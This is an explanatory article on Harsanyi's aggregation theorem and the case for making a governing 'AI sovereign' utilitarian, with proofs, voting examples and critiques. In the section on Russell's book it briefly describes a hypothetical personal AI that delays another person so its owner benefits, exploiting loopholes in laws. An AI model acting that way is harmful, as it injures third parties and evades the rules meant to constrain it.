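# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem as a basis for utilitarian AI sovereigns

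## What problem would a governing AI need the theorem for?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what is now called his aggregation theorem, which concerns how a group's preferences should relate to those of its members. If each member and the group as a whole rank risky options by expected utility, and the group follows its members whenever they all agree, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi took this result as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Some writers on AI safety have since argued that if an AI system ever governs on everyone's behalf, the theorem is a reason to make that system utilitarian.

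The name for such a system comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems by the part they play in decisions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad, perhaps very long-range goals without waiting for orders. Bostrom's definition doesn't require great power. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI that worked in an office and never took over anything would also be a sovereign. The argument from Harsanyi's theorem concerns a narrower class, so here "AI sovereign" means an AI system that acts on its own judgement on behalf of a whole population, with enough power that its choices settle what happens.

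A sovereign AI cannot avoid taking sides. Imagine a dam that would bring cheap electricity to a large city but flood a valley where two thousand people live. An oracle would advise on whether to build it and a genie would follow orders, but a human would still make the decision. A sovereign has to decide for itself, and even leaving the valley alone would favour its residents over the city's. To choose consistently across thousands of such cases, it needs a ranking of outcomes, but the people it acts for rank them differently.

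A rule of making only changes that harm nobody, though it might seem safer, would give the sovereign too little guidance on policy. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). Abolishing a tax on one commodity, together with suitable payments between people, can leave everyone better off. But many payment schemes would do so, some better for one group and some for another, and the rule does not choose among them. Arrow also saw no reason to rule out every change that leaves someone worse off than they are now, unless one thinks the present state deserves protection on ethical grounds.

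A milder version of the problem already exists. Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare pairs of answers and training a "reward model" to predict which answer they will prefer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that the usual methods assume everyone's judgements reflect a single true reward function. When people's preferences do differ, training still combines them, using a rule that nobody chose and that is hard to inspect.

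A well-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have the AI look past people's stated wishes. In an example from an older version of the entry on the proposal in the LessWrong forum's wiki, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this helps Fred by handing him box B. Yudkowsky's AI would do the same for humanity. It would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and had characters closer to the ones they hope to have, and then determine "the desires which converge", as LessWrong's current entry puts it. This may remove disagreements that rest on ignorance or haste, but it may not remove others. The valley's residents could know everything about the dam and still want to keep their homes, while the city's residents, equally well informed, still want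 the power. The AI would then still need a way to combine these better-informed wishes.

### What rankings alone cannot deliver

The obvious way to combine preferences, asking people to rank the options and then counting, can fail to identify a best option. Arrow opened his 1950 paper with this old difficulty, using three voters who must choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first voter ranks them in that order. The second puts cold war first, then hot war, then disarmament. The third puts hot war first, then disarmament, then cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament, so whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another.

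More elaborate counting rules avoid the circle, but they disagree with one another. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its ballots to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. A method called ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities. Here they form a cycle, so the method discards the narrowest one, A's one-vote lead over B, and B wins.

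Arrow showed that a better counting rule would not solve this problem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking while also following unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and preventing any one person from dictating the result. Individual rankings leave out how one person's utility compares with another's. Arrow restated his result to say that, without such comparisons, every satisfactory method of passing from individual tastes to social preferences is either dictatorial or imposed. An imposed method fixes the order of some options regardless of what people want.

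A ranking records the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. A city resident who ranks the dam first may need the electricity to run a dialysis machine or may just want a smaller bill, and the ballot is the same in both cases. Harsanyi's theorem uses more information than a ranking provides, drawn from how people choose when they are unsure what they will get.

### Measuring preferences with risk

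A prospect, or lottery, is an option that gives each possible outcome a stated probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use the example of leaving an umbrella at home when rain and sunshine are equally likely: the prospect is a 50% chance of getting wet and a 50% chance of staying dry. The expected utility of a prospect is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave conditions under which a person's preferences over prospects fit this formula. There are several versions of these expected utility axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list four:

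- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other. The person can always compare them.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks prospect A no lower than B, and B no lower than C, also ranks A no lower than C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some further prospect into both A and B does not change which of the two the person prefers.
- Continuity: suppose the first of three prospects is better than the second, and the second better than the third. Then some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other gamble between them is worse than it. No outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

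If someone's preferences meet these conditions (and some technical assumptions about how to simplify a lottery whose prizes are lotteries), we can assign each outcome a number so that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected value is higher. This assignment is the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function.

The numbers can be found by offering gambles. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, with strawberries and apples in between. Set the utility of a banana at 1 and that of a coconut at 0. Now offer Ann a choice between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that yields a banana with some probability and otherwise a coconut, and vary the probability until she is indifferent. Say this happens at 60%. Then the strawberry has the same utility as the gamble:

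0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

If Ann had wanted a 95% chance of the banana before giving up the strawberry, the strawberry's utility would have been 0.95, close to the banana's. So the method measures how far apart the fruits are in her preferences, as well as their order. Suppose the same method gives the apple a utility of 0.3.

These numbers also predict Ann's choices among gambles she has never faced, such as a coin toss between a strawberry and an apple. Ann is indifferent between the strawberry and a 60% chance of a banana, and between the apple and a 30% chance of one, so the axioms allow replacing each fruit with its matching gamble. The coin toss then amounts to a banana with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and otherwise a coconut. Its utility is therefore 0.45, the average of 0.6 and 0.3. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the expected utility formula comes from repeating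 this kind of substitution and applying the ordinary laws of probability. The scale can also extend beyond the banana and the coconut. If Ann is indifferent between a banana and an 80% chance of grapes (otherwise a coconut), the grapes get 1/0.8, or 1.25.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the end points was arbitrary. Multiply every number by 2 and add 3, and the new scale does the same job:

| Fruit | Utility *u* | Rescaled utility 2*u* + 3 |
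|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 5 |
| Strawberry | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Apple | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Coconut | 0 | 3 |

The 60% gamble on a banana is now worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, which still equals the strawberry's value. The ranking of all prospects stays the same, because the expected value of 2*u* + 3 is always twice the expected value of *u*, plus 3. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give the general rule that one may multiply a vNM utility function by any positive number and add any constant, and that no other change preserves the expected utility formula. Squaring the original numbers, for instance, keeps the four fruits in order but gives the strawberry 0.36, while its matching gamble is still worth 0.6.

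The arbitrary choice of zero and unit doesn't affect comparisons within one person's preferences. Ann's strawberry lies 60% of the way from coconut to banana on both scales. But the choice can change the result when an AI adds up different people's utilities. Suppose Bob has the same tastes as Ann, and an AI can turn Ann's strawberry into a banana only by turning Bob's strawberry into a coconut. If both people are on the first scale, Ann gains 0.4 and Bob loses 0.6, so the change lowers the total. If Ann is on the second scale and Bob is on the first, Ann gains 0.8 and Bob still loses 0.6, so the change raises the total, even though Ann's preferences are the same. The axioms supply a scale for each person but no way to convert between one person's units and another's. It is a separate question whether either scale measures how well someone's life is going.

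### From individuals to society

Harsanyi's theorem links these individual scales to a social preference, the ranking that a society, a moral observer or a governing AI uses to choose between prospects. It does so through the ex ante Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one prospect to another if everyone prefers it before the outcome is known. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a slightly stronger form, which requires only that one person pref ​er the prospect and everyone else find it at least as good.

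The principle is "ex ante", or "beforehand", because it depends only on what each person prefers before the outcome is known. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have an apple, or they can toss a coin, with the winner getting a banana and the loser a coconut. The apple has utility 0.3 for each of them and the coin toss 0.5, so both prefer the toss, and by the principle society should prefer it too, even though the loser will wish they had taken the apple. The principle also makes social choice depend only on individuals, because Harsanyi wanted to leave no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal ...".

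Harsanyi had lived under states with interests of their own. According to Arrow's memoir of him, *John C. Harsanyi* (2001), he grew up in Budapest in a family of Jewish descent and had to do forced labour after the Germans entered Hungary in 1944. He escaped from a railway station as the Nazis were about to deport his unit, and hid in a monastery. In 1950 he fled the communist government and reached Australia, where he took up economics because the local sociology did not suit him. He was still new to economics when he published the two papers that matter here, in 1953 and 1955. He shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics for his later work on game theory.

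Arrow traces both papers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk and Abram Bergson's social welfare function, both then current in economics. Bergson, an economist, had proposed in 1938 that social welfare is some function *W*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) of the utilities of the *n* members of society, which rises whenever one person's utility rises and the others' stay the same. Many functions meet this requirement, including a sum of utilities and a formula that gives extra weight to gains for the badly off. Harsanyi noticed that societies, like individuals, have to choose among risky prospects as well as certain outcomes, and he asked which of Bergson's functions would remain possible if society's choices also had to obey the expected utility axioms.

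In his short 1953 paper, Harsanyi imagined an observer judging how a society should distribute income. Because people may favour their own position, this observer does not know which position they will occupy and has an equal chance of each. If they choose by expected utility, they will rank societies by the average utility of their members. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that this conclusion follows "without any additional ethical postulates". Putting oneself in someone else's place takes a good deal of empathy, and *The Homeless Observer* (2010), a history of Harsanyi's early work, describes how he relied on empathetic understanding in these years before he turned to the more distant viewpoint of game theory.

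In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi restated the observer argument and added the aggregation theorem, which needs no imaginary observer. People keep their own identities and preferences, society has its own ranking, and the ex ante Pareto principle connects the two. Writers who apply Harsanyi to an AI sovereign rely mainly on the theorem. The AI's ranking replaces society's and has to combine the population's preferences over prospects.

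## What does the theorem prove, and how?

Suppose an AI sovereign acts for *n* people and has to rank all the lotteries over some finite set of outcomes. Each person's preferences over these lotteries obey the expected utility axioms, so each has a vNM utility function: *U*₁ for the first person, *U*₂ for the second, and so on up to *U*ₙ. The AI's own ranking obeys the axioms too, which gives it a utility function *W*. Suppose also that whenever all *n* people are indifferent between two lotteries, the AI is indifferent as well. Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that *W* must then have the form

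*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ + *c*.

The weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and the constant *c* stay the same whichever lotteries the AI compares. With two people, weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of zero, a lottery worth 0.5 to the first person and 0.8 to the second scores 1.8. The AI prefers it to a lottery worth 0.7 and 0.3, which scores 1.7.

The constant doesn't affect any choice, because it adds the same amount to every score. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes social utility as a weighted sum once its zero point is suitably chosen. The theorem also holds in reverse. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state that society satisfies the indifference condition if and only if its utility function has this form.

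The theorem concerns only what the AI chooses, not how it works inside. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, notes that an agent can choose as if it were maximising expected utility without having any concept of utility. Similarly, an AI that meets Harsanyi's conditions need not store anybody's utility function or add anything up, though its choices will match those of a system that does.

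### How unanimity fixes the signs of the weights

Nothing so far prevents the weights from being negative. Hänni points out that *W* = −(*U*₁ + … + *U*ₙ) passes the indifference test. An AI with this utility function ranks lotteries by how badly people fare, but when everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the sum is the same for both and the AI is indifferent too. To exclude such an AI, one needs a stronger version of the Pareto principle. There are several, and each puts its own limit on the weights:

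| Version | Condition on society | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Indifferent whenever everyone is | Positive, negative or zero |
| Weak Pareto | Prefers *p* to *q* whenever everyone does | None negative, not all zero |
| Semistrong Pareto | Finds *p* at least as good as *q* whenever everyone does | None negative |
| Strong Pareto | As semistrong, and prefers *p* if at least one person also prefers it | One can choose them all positive |

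Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* condenses Weymark's results to one page and presents the indifference, semistrong and strong versions side by side.

The weak version requires at least one pair of lotteries in which everybody strictly prefers the same one. If Ann and Bob disagree about everything, the condition never applies, and an AI could ignore both of them without violating it. Where such a pair exists, the limit on the weights follows from a short argument. If everyone finds *p* at least as good as *q*, we can mix a small chance of the unanimously preferred lottery into *p*, and the same chance of its rival into *q*. Everyone then strictly prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too. As the chance shrinks to zero, the AI must by continuity find *p* at least as good as *q*, which is the semistrong condition. The weights cannot all be zero, because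 the AI would then be indifferent between the two lotteries that everybody ranks the same way.

Weak Pareto still allows a dictator. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, notes that a society satisfying only this version may always follow one person, who has a weight of 1 while everyone else has 0. The semistrong version also allows an AI that is indifferent between all lotteries. Strong Pareto excludes both. If Ann prefers *p* to another lottery and everyone else is indifferent, the AI must prefer *p* too, so her preferences must add something to its score.

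Harsanyi's 1955 proof used Pareto indifference, though a footnote in the same paper suggested strong Pareto. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he did not adopt strong Pareto as his premise until 1992. Strong Pareto is the natural version for an AI that is supposed to serve everybody. From here on, "the Pareto principle" means strong Pareto.

### A proof with two people and some fruit

The philosopher John Broome, who did much to make the theorem known among ethicists, remarked that its additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk try to give a proof that anyone can follow, using an example with two people, Ann and Bob, and some fruit.

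In this example, Ann and Bob have new tastes. Both still like bananas best and coconuts least, with utilities of 1 and 0. An apple is worth *a* = 0.6 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* = 0.5 to Bob. We want to find the AI's utility, *x*, for the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

The AI's scale needs end points too, so let bananas for both have utility 1 and coconuts for both have utility 0. By the Pareto principle, every other way of handing out the fruit falls between these. Suppose a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has utility *w* = 0.4. This means the AI is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 40% chance of bananas for both and a 60% chance of coconuts for both. Suppose the reverse, a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob, has utility *v* = 0.6.

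The proof starts by comparing two ways of using a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

1. In both rows Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and otherwise gets a coconut. Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry and otherwise gets a coconut. Neither of them minds which row the AI uses, so by the Pareto principle the AI is indifferent between the rows.

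2. Next, find the AI's utility for an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (otherwise a coconut). Bob has a coconut either way. By the Pareto principle again, the AI is indifferent between this outcome and a 60% chance of "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob", with coconuts for both otherwise. Those have utilities of 0.4 and 0, so the outcome is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, or *a*·*w*.

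3. The same reasoning for Bob's strawberry, with a coconut for Ann, gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or *s*·*v*.

4. The "separately" row is therefore worth half of 0.24 plus half of 0.30, which is 0.27. The "together" row is worth half of *x* plus half of 0. Since the AI is indifferent between the rows, half of *x* equals 0.27, and *x* = 0.54.

In symbols,

*x* = *a*·*w* + *s*·*v*.

The AI's utility is Ann's utility times 0.4 plus Bob's utility times 0.6. The proof did not assume a weighted sum at the outset. The numbers *w* and *v* were only the AI's utilities when one person alone gets a banana, but they also determine its utility for every other combination of fruit. When both people get bananas, *a* and *s* are both 1, so the formula gives *w* + *v*. That outcome has utility 1 by definition, so the two weights must add up to 1. With three people the proof works the same way, with a three-way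 draw instead of a coin toss.

As with Ann's own utilities, the adding and multiplying come from the laws of probability. The Pareto principle matters mainly in step 1, where it implies that fruit people receive together is worth as much as fruit they receive separately with the same chances. An egalitarian might prefer the "together" row, because Ann and Bob do well or badly together. Someone else might prefer the "separately" row, because somebody is sure to get a fruit they like. The Pareto principle rules out both preferences, since neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to share them. Anyone who objects to the theorem on grounds of equality has to reject either this step or the expected utility axioms that the other steps rely on.

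We can also remove the weights by rescaling each person's utilities. If we shrink Ann's scale so that a banana is worth 0.4 to her, and Bob's so that a banana is worth 0.6 to him, then Ann's apple has utility 0.24, Bob's strawberry has utility 0.30, and the AI's utility is the simple sum of the two. So whether Harsanyi's formula shows a weighted sum or a simple one depends only on the units used for people's utilities.

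### The general argument

The general argument has two steps. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) uses the same steps with somewhat different premises. First, every lottery gives each person some expected utility, so we can describe it by a list of *n* numbers. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference so is the AI. Its score therefore depends only on the list, which means *W* = *f*(*U*₁, …, *U*ₙ) for some function *f*. Second, if a fair coin decides between a lottery with list **u** and another with list **v**, each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, so the coin toss has the list halfway between **u** and **v**. The AI also obeys expected utility theory, so its score for the toss is the average of its scores for the two lotteries.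 The value of *f* at the halfway point is therefore halfway between its values at **u** and **v**, and biased coins give the corresponding result at every other point on the line between them. So *f* cannot curve and must be affine, meaning that it is a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a constant.

Some readers find this too easy. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* applies the same reasoning to a traveller who cares only about how far away a holiday is and how long it lasts, and who can buy lotteries between holidays. It defines a lottery's "remoteness" as the average distance of its possible destinations, and its "duration" in the same way. If the traveller evaluates lotteries by expected value, this seems to imply that the value of a holiday is a weighted sum of remoteness and duration, which would rule out someone for whom the first thousand kilometres matter more than the tenth thousand.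 According to the post, the trick is in the definition, which forces the traveller to treat a coin flip between 10,000 km and no trip as if it were a trip of 5,000 km. The post argues that Harsanyi does the same thing, using assumptions that each look harmless but are very demanding in combination.

The post is right that the premises are stronger together than they look separately. But its holiday definition is arbitrary, because nobody has a reason to equate a gamble on Australia with a guaranteed trip to somewhere half as far. In Harsanyi's setting, a lottery has the same utility for Ann as some guaranteed outcome because she is indifferent between them. The AI defers to her by treating the two as equally good for her. A critic of the theorem still has to explain why the AI should not defer to Ann on this, or why its own choices may depart from expected utility theory.

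### A gap in Harsanyi's proof

Harsanyi's own proof assumed, without saying so, that some prospects benefit one person and leave everyone else at zero. He began with the lemma that if one prospect is worth some multiple of another on everyone's scale, it is worth the same multiple on society's. He needed the single-person prospects to get from this lemma to a sum.

The fruit proof makes the same assumption, because it uses outcomes in which Ann's fruit changes and Bob's does not. In real life, one person's situation can't always change without the other's. If Ann and Bob share a house with a single thermostat, no outcome gives Ann a warm room and Bob a cold one. The assumption also works best when people care only about their own fruit. If Ann is envious, giving Bob a banana changes her utility as well as his.

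The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out the gap in 1983, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi did not make the assumption explicit until 1992. The theorem does not need the assumption. D'Aspremont and Mongin credit this discovery to work by Domotor in 1979 and by the economist Kim Border in 1981, so it seems to predate Resnik's article. Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1984) and Border's *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem* (1985) gave further proofs. In *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem without selfish preferences* (1986), Stephen Selinger dropped the requirement that people be selfish, but doubted that the theorem gave much support to average utilitarianism. Weymark surveyed this literature in the early 1990s, and in 1992 the economist Peter Hammond published a simpler proof.

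Hänni's proof, which draws on Hammond's, represents each person's utility function as a row of numbers, one for each outcome, and does the same for the AI's. Suppose the AI's row contains something that no weighted sum of the people's rows (plus a constant) can reproduce, such as a liking for monuments that nobody else shares. Linear algebra lets us isolate this leftover part as a separate row at right angles to every person's row. If we start from a lottery in which all outcomes are equally likely and shift a little probability from outcomes where the leftover is negative to outcomes where it is positive, the AI's expected utility rises, but the right angles ensure that no person's changes. The AI then prefers one lottery to another when every person is indifferent between them, which Pareto indifference forbids. The leftover must therefore be zero, so the AI's utility is a weighted sum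 of the people's utilities, plus a constant.

This proof doesn't rely on changing what happens to Ann while leaving Bob unaffected. An AI sovereign could rarely make such a change, because people share laws and a climate, and they care about one another. Harsanyi's original proof does rely on such changes, so it would cover very little of what the AI decides.

### When the weights are unique

The repaired theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that there is only one set of them. If two neighbours in the valley, Dora and Emil, rank every lottery the same way and their utilities are written on the same scale, then *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the same function. Weights of 1 and 1 then give the same ranking as weights of 2 and 0, or even 3 and −1. This is why, under strong Pareto, one can choose positive weights but doesn't have to. Nobody could tell from the AI's choices alone whether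 it counts Dora and Emil equally or ignores one of them, and it makes no practical difference as long as the two go on agreeing.

A condition called independent prospects removes this slack. It requires that, for each person, there are two lotteries such that the person prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. In the fruit example, changing only Ann's fruit provides such a pair for her. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008) explain in the introduction to *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that when the condition holds, the weights are unique up to a common factor. Doubling all of them leaves every choice the same, so only their ratios matter.

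The condition can also fail when no two people have the same preferences. Suppose a third person, Flora, has a utility function that is the average of Ann's and Bob's. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 then give the same ranking as weights of ½, ½ and 1. Unless there is at least one additional outcome for each additional person, someone's utility function will be a mixture of other people's, so an AI that ranks only a hundred policies on behalf of a million people cannot have unique weights. It could have them if its ranking also covered many more hypothetical outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that ethical theory may consider such outcomes, even ones that could never occur in practice. *Uniqueness of the weights in Harsanyi-type theorems* (Amarante 2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness in a more general setting.

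The theorem leaves more undetermined when people cannot compare every pair of lotteries. Danan and colleagues extended it to this case by representing each person with a set of utility functions. One lottery is better than another for a person only if every function in that person's set agrees. Society's ranking is still utilitarian in a generalised sense, but constructing it now requires choosing functions from each person's set as well as weights, and there may be more than one way to choose both.

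### What goes wrong with a different formula

Imagine that the designers of an AI sovereign want it to care about equality. They have it take the square root of each person's utility before adding. Square roots rise quickly at first and then level off: going from 0 to 0.25 adds 0.5 to the score, while going from 0.75 to 1 adds only 0.13. Gains to people with little therefore count for more. This AI chooses by the expected value of √*u*₁ + √*u*₂, and it faces the following options:

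| Option | Utility for person 1 | Utility for person 2 | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.26 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 (expected) | 0.5 (expected) | 1 |

The AI picks C, but both people prefer the coin flip, which is worth 0.5 to each of them, compared with 0.4 for C. The designers wanted to protect whoever might end up with little, but their system overrides a preference that both people share.

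An AI that used a weighted sum with positive weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ could not do this, because the coin flip would score 0.5(*w*₁ + *w*₂) and C only 0.4(*w*₁ + *w*₂). Apart from rounding, the square-root AI's scores for these options match the formula 2.32 − 1.32*u*₁ − 1.32*u*₂. Among them, an AI designed to favour equality therefore makes the same choices as one that gives everyone a negative weight and tries to keep total utility down.

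The same clash occurs for any equal outcome worth between 0.25 and 0.5 to each person. A gentler curve narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it. If the designers raise utilities to the power 0.9 instead of taking square roots, the clash still occurs between about 0.46 and 0.5. A formula that curves the other way causes the opposite problem. An AI that adds the squares of utilities gives the coin flip a score of 1 and an equal outcome of 0.6 each a score of only 0.72, so it would choose the coin flip even though both people prefer the equal outcome.

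The designers could try taking the square roots of people's *expected* utilities. The coin flip would then score √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41 and beat C, as both people prefer. But A and B would still score 1 each, so the AI would rate the coin flip between them above either one, which the independence axiom forbids. The designers can keep the square root only by giving up unanimity or expected utility. Many egalitarians reply that we should give up one of the two.

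An AI that adds utilities can still care about how money is distributed. Suppose £100 has utility 1 for each of two people, £50 has utility 0.71 and £25 has utility 0.5, because each extra pound matters less than the one before. The AI will then split £100 evenly, for a total of 1.42, rather than give it all to one person, for a total of 1. Each person's attitude to gambling with money already reflects how much less the later pounds matter to them, so taking a further square root of the utilities would discount those pounds twice. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about Yudkowsky's proposal, concludes that intuitions about how to distribute good things are a poor guide to distributing utility. It advises designers to give up any separate term for equality. That advice assumes that the expected utility axioms and the Pareto principle deserve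 more trust than the intuition for equality, which the example alone cannot establish.

### Weights, scale and population

The theorem fixes the form of the AI's ranking but leaves the weights open. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms to determine them. Suppose the city in the dam example has a million residents, each with a utility of 1 if the AI builds the dam and 0 if it doesn't, and the valley has two thousand residents with the reverse utilities. With equal weights, building the dam scores 1,000,000 and not building it scores 2,000. If each valley resident has more than 500 times the weight of a city resident, not building scores higher. Both rankings satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. The Pareto principle doesn't rule out either one, because the city and the valley disagree about the only choice.

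Whether a 500 to 1 ratio of weights is unfair depends on the utility scales the weights go with. Fleurbaey and colleagues show this dependence with two people. Halving all of the second person's utility numbers describes the same preferences in different units, so we must double that person's weight to keep the social ranking unchanged. In the dam example, the step from 0 to 1 stands for losing one's home in the valley and perhaps for a slightly larger electricity bill in the city. A weight of 500 could correct for that difference or reflect favouritism, and the theorem offers no way to tell which. D'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which swapping two people's utility numbers makes no difference to society. The condition is attractive only if a utility of 0.6 already means the same for one person as for another.

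The theorem also assumes a fixed list of *n* people, and its formula has one term for each. With a fixed list, maximising total utility and maximising average utility rank policies the same way, since dividing every total by *n* leaves the order unchanged. They can rank policies differently when a decision affects how many people will exist. Suppose, on some common scale, that one policy leads to ten people with a utility of 1 each and another to twenty people with 0.6 each. The second has a higher total, 12 against 10, but a lower average. An AI that governed for generations would often make such choices, for example through housing and health policy. Covering them requires a further theorem with its own premises. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) provides one, which extends Harsanyi's result to populations of different sizes and leads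 to a family of rules based on total utility.

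## How is the theorem used to argue for a utilitarian AI?

In 2013 Alex Mennen applied the theorem to AI on LessWrong, in the post about Yudkowsky's proposal that advises designers to give up any separate term for equality. Mennen had in mind a "Friendly AI", a powerful system that must turn everyone's preferences into a single utility function. The obvious method is to put people's utilities on a common scale and add them up. Many people dislike it, often because a sum could favour a "utility monster", an imagined being that gets far more out of resources than anyone else. Mennen replied that the alternatives are worse, and offered three axioms in support:

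1. Every person obeys the expected utility axioms, and so does the AI.
2. If every person prefers one option to another, the AI prefers it too.
3. For at least one pair of options, every person prefers the same one.

It follows that the AI maximises the expected value of some weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi had used a different condition, that the AI must be indifferent whenever everyone else is. Mennen expected some readers to resist this condition, since they might see no harm in the AI wanting a monument in the town square when nobody else cares whether there is one.

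The harm occurs when a lottery combines the monument with something people do care about. Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 0.5 to a plain square and 0.6 to a square with a monument. It also assigns 1 to clean drinking water and 0 to dirty water, and everyone prefers the clean water.

| Lottery | 95% chance | 5% chance | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Plain square | Clean water | 0.525 |
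| Second | Monument | Dirty water | 0.57 |

Everyone cares only about the water, so they prefer the first lottery, but the AI picks the second. If the AI liked monuments less, a smaller chance of the water would produce the same clash. Its liking for monuments must therefore be exactly zero, which is Harsanyi's condition. Mennen refers readers to Harsanyi's 1955 paper for the rest of the proof. That paper left a gap, which later proofs have closed.

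Mennen defends the third axiom by saying that even bitter enemies care about something besides thwarting each other. But in a large population, two people with exactly opposite preferences are enough to make the axiom false. Designers can avoid this problem by assuming strong Pareto instead, which also rules out an AI that serves only its owner.

Mennen thinks that equality is good only because people are risk averse, and that their vNM utilities already account for this. The theorem doesn't show that equality has no other value. Someone who believes it has other value may, for the sake of equality, accept an occasional choice that everyone rejects.

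### One machine, many people

The computer scientist Stuart Russell came to the same problem from robotics. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn about from human behaviour. A machine that serves one person doesn't have to combine different people's preferences. But Rohin Shah, summarising the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, writes that if everyone has their own machine, those who care least about others have an advantage, because their machines can use plans that a considerate person's machine would reject. When Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, her machine might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Laws against such tricks would have loopholes that a superintelligent machine could probably find.

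A utilitarian machine wouldn't favour its owner, Harriet, but it would face what Russell calls the "Somalia problem". It would leave to help people in Somalia, who need it more than she does, so nobody would buy it. This objection is weaker against an AI sovereign, which has no single owner, though the people who pay to build one might raise it too.

In the slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell credits Harsanyi with showing that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a linear combination of people's preferences, provided they agree about how likely different futures are. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* compares a machine that decides for many people to a moral government, except that the machine "has no preferences of its own". This makes the Pareto principle more plausible for an AI than for a human ruler, who may have convictions that seem to justify overriding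 a unanimous public. A machine without preferences has nothing of its own to weigh against what everyone wants.

Abram Demski, another writer on AI safety, argues that any altruist already acts on some weighted sum of people's utilities if they prefer every change that helps at least one person and hurts nobody, and if their choices obey the expected utility axioms. In his view, only the weights remain to be settled. Suppose a donor can give to a charity that saves a few lives in Argentina or one that saves many in Brazil. If the donor refuses to compare one person's utility with another's, they cannot choose between the charities, even though they would rather give to either than do nothing.

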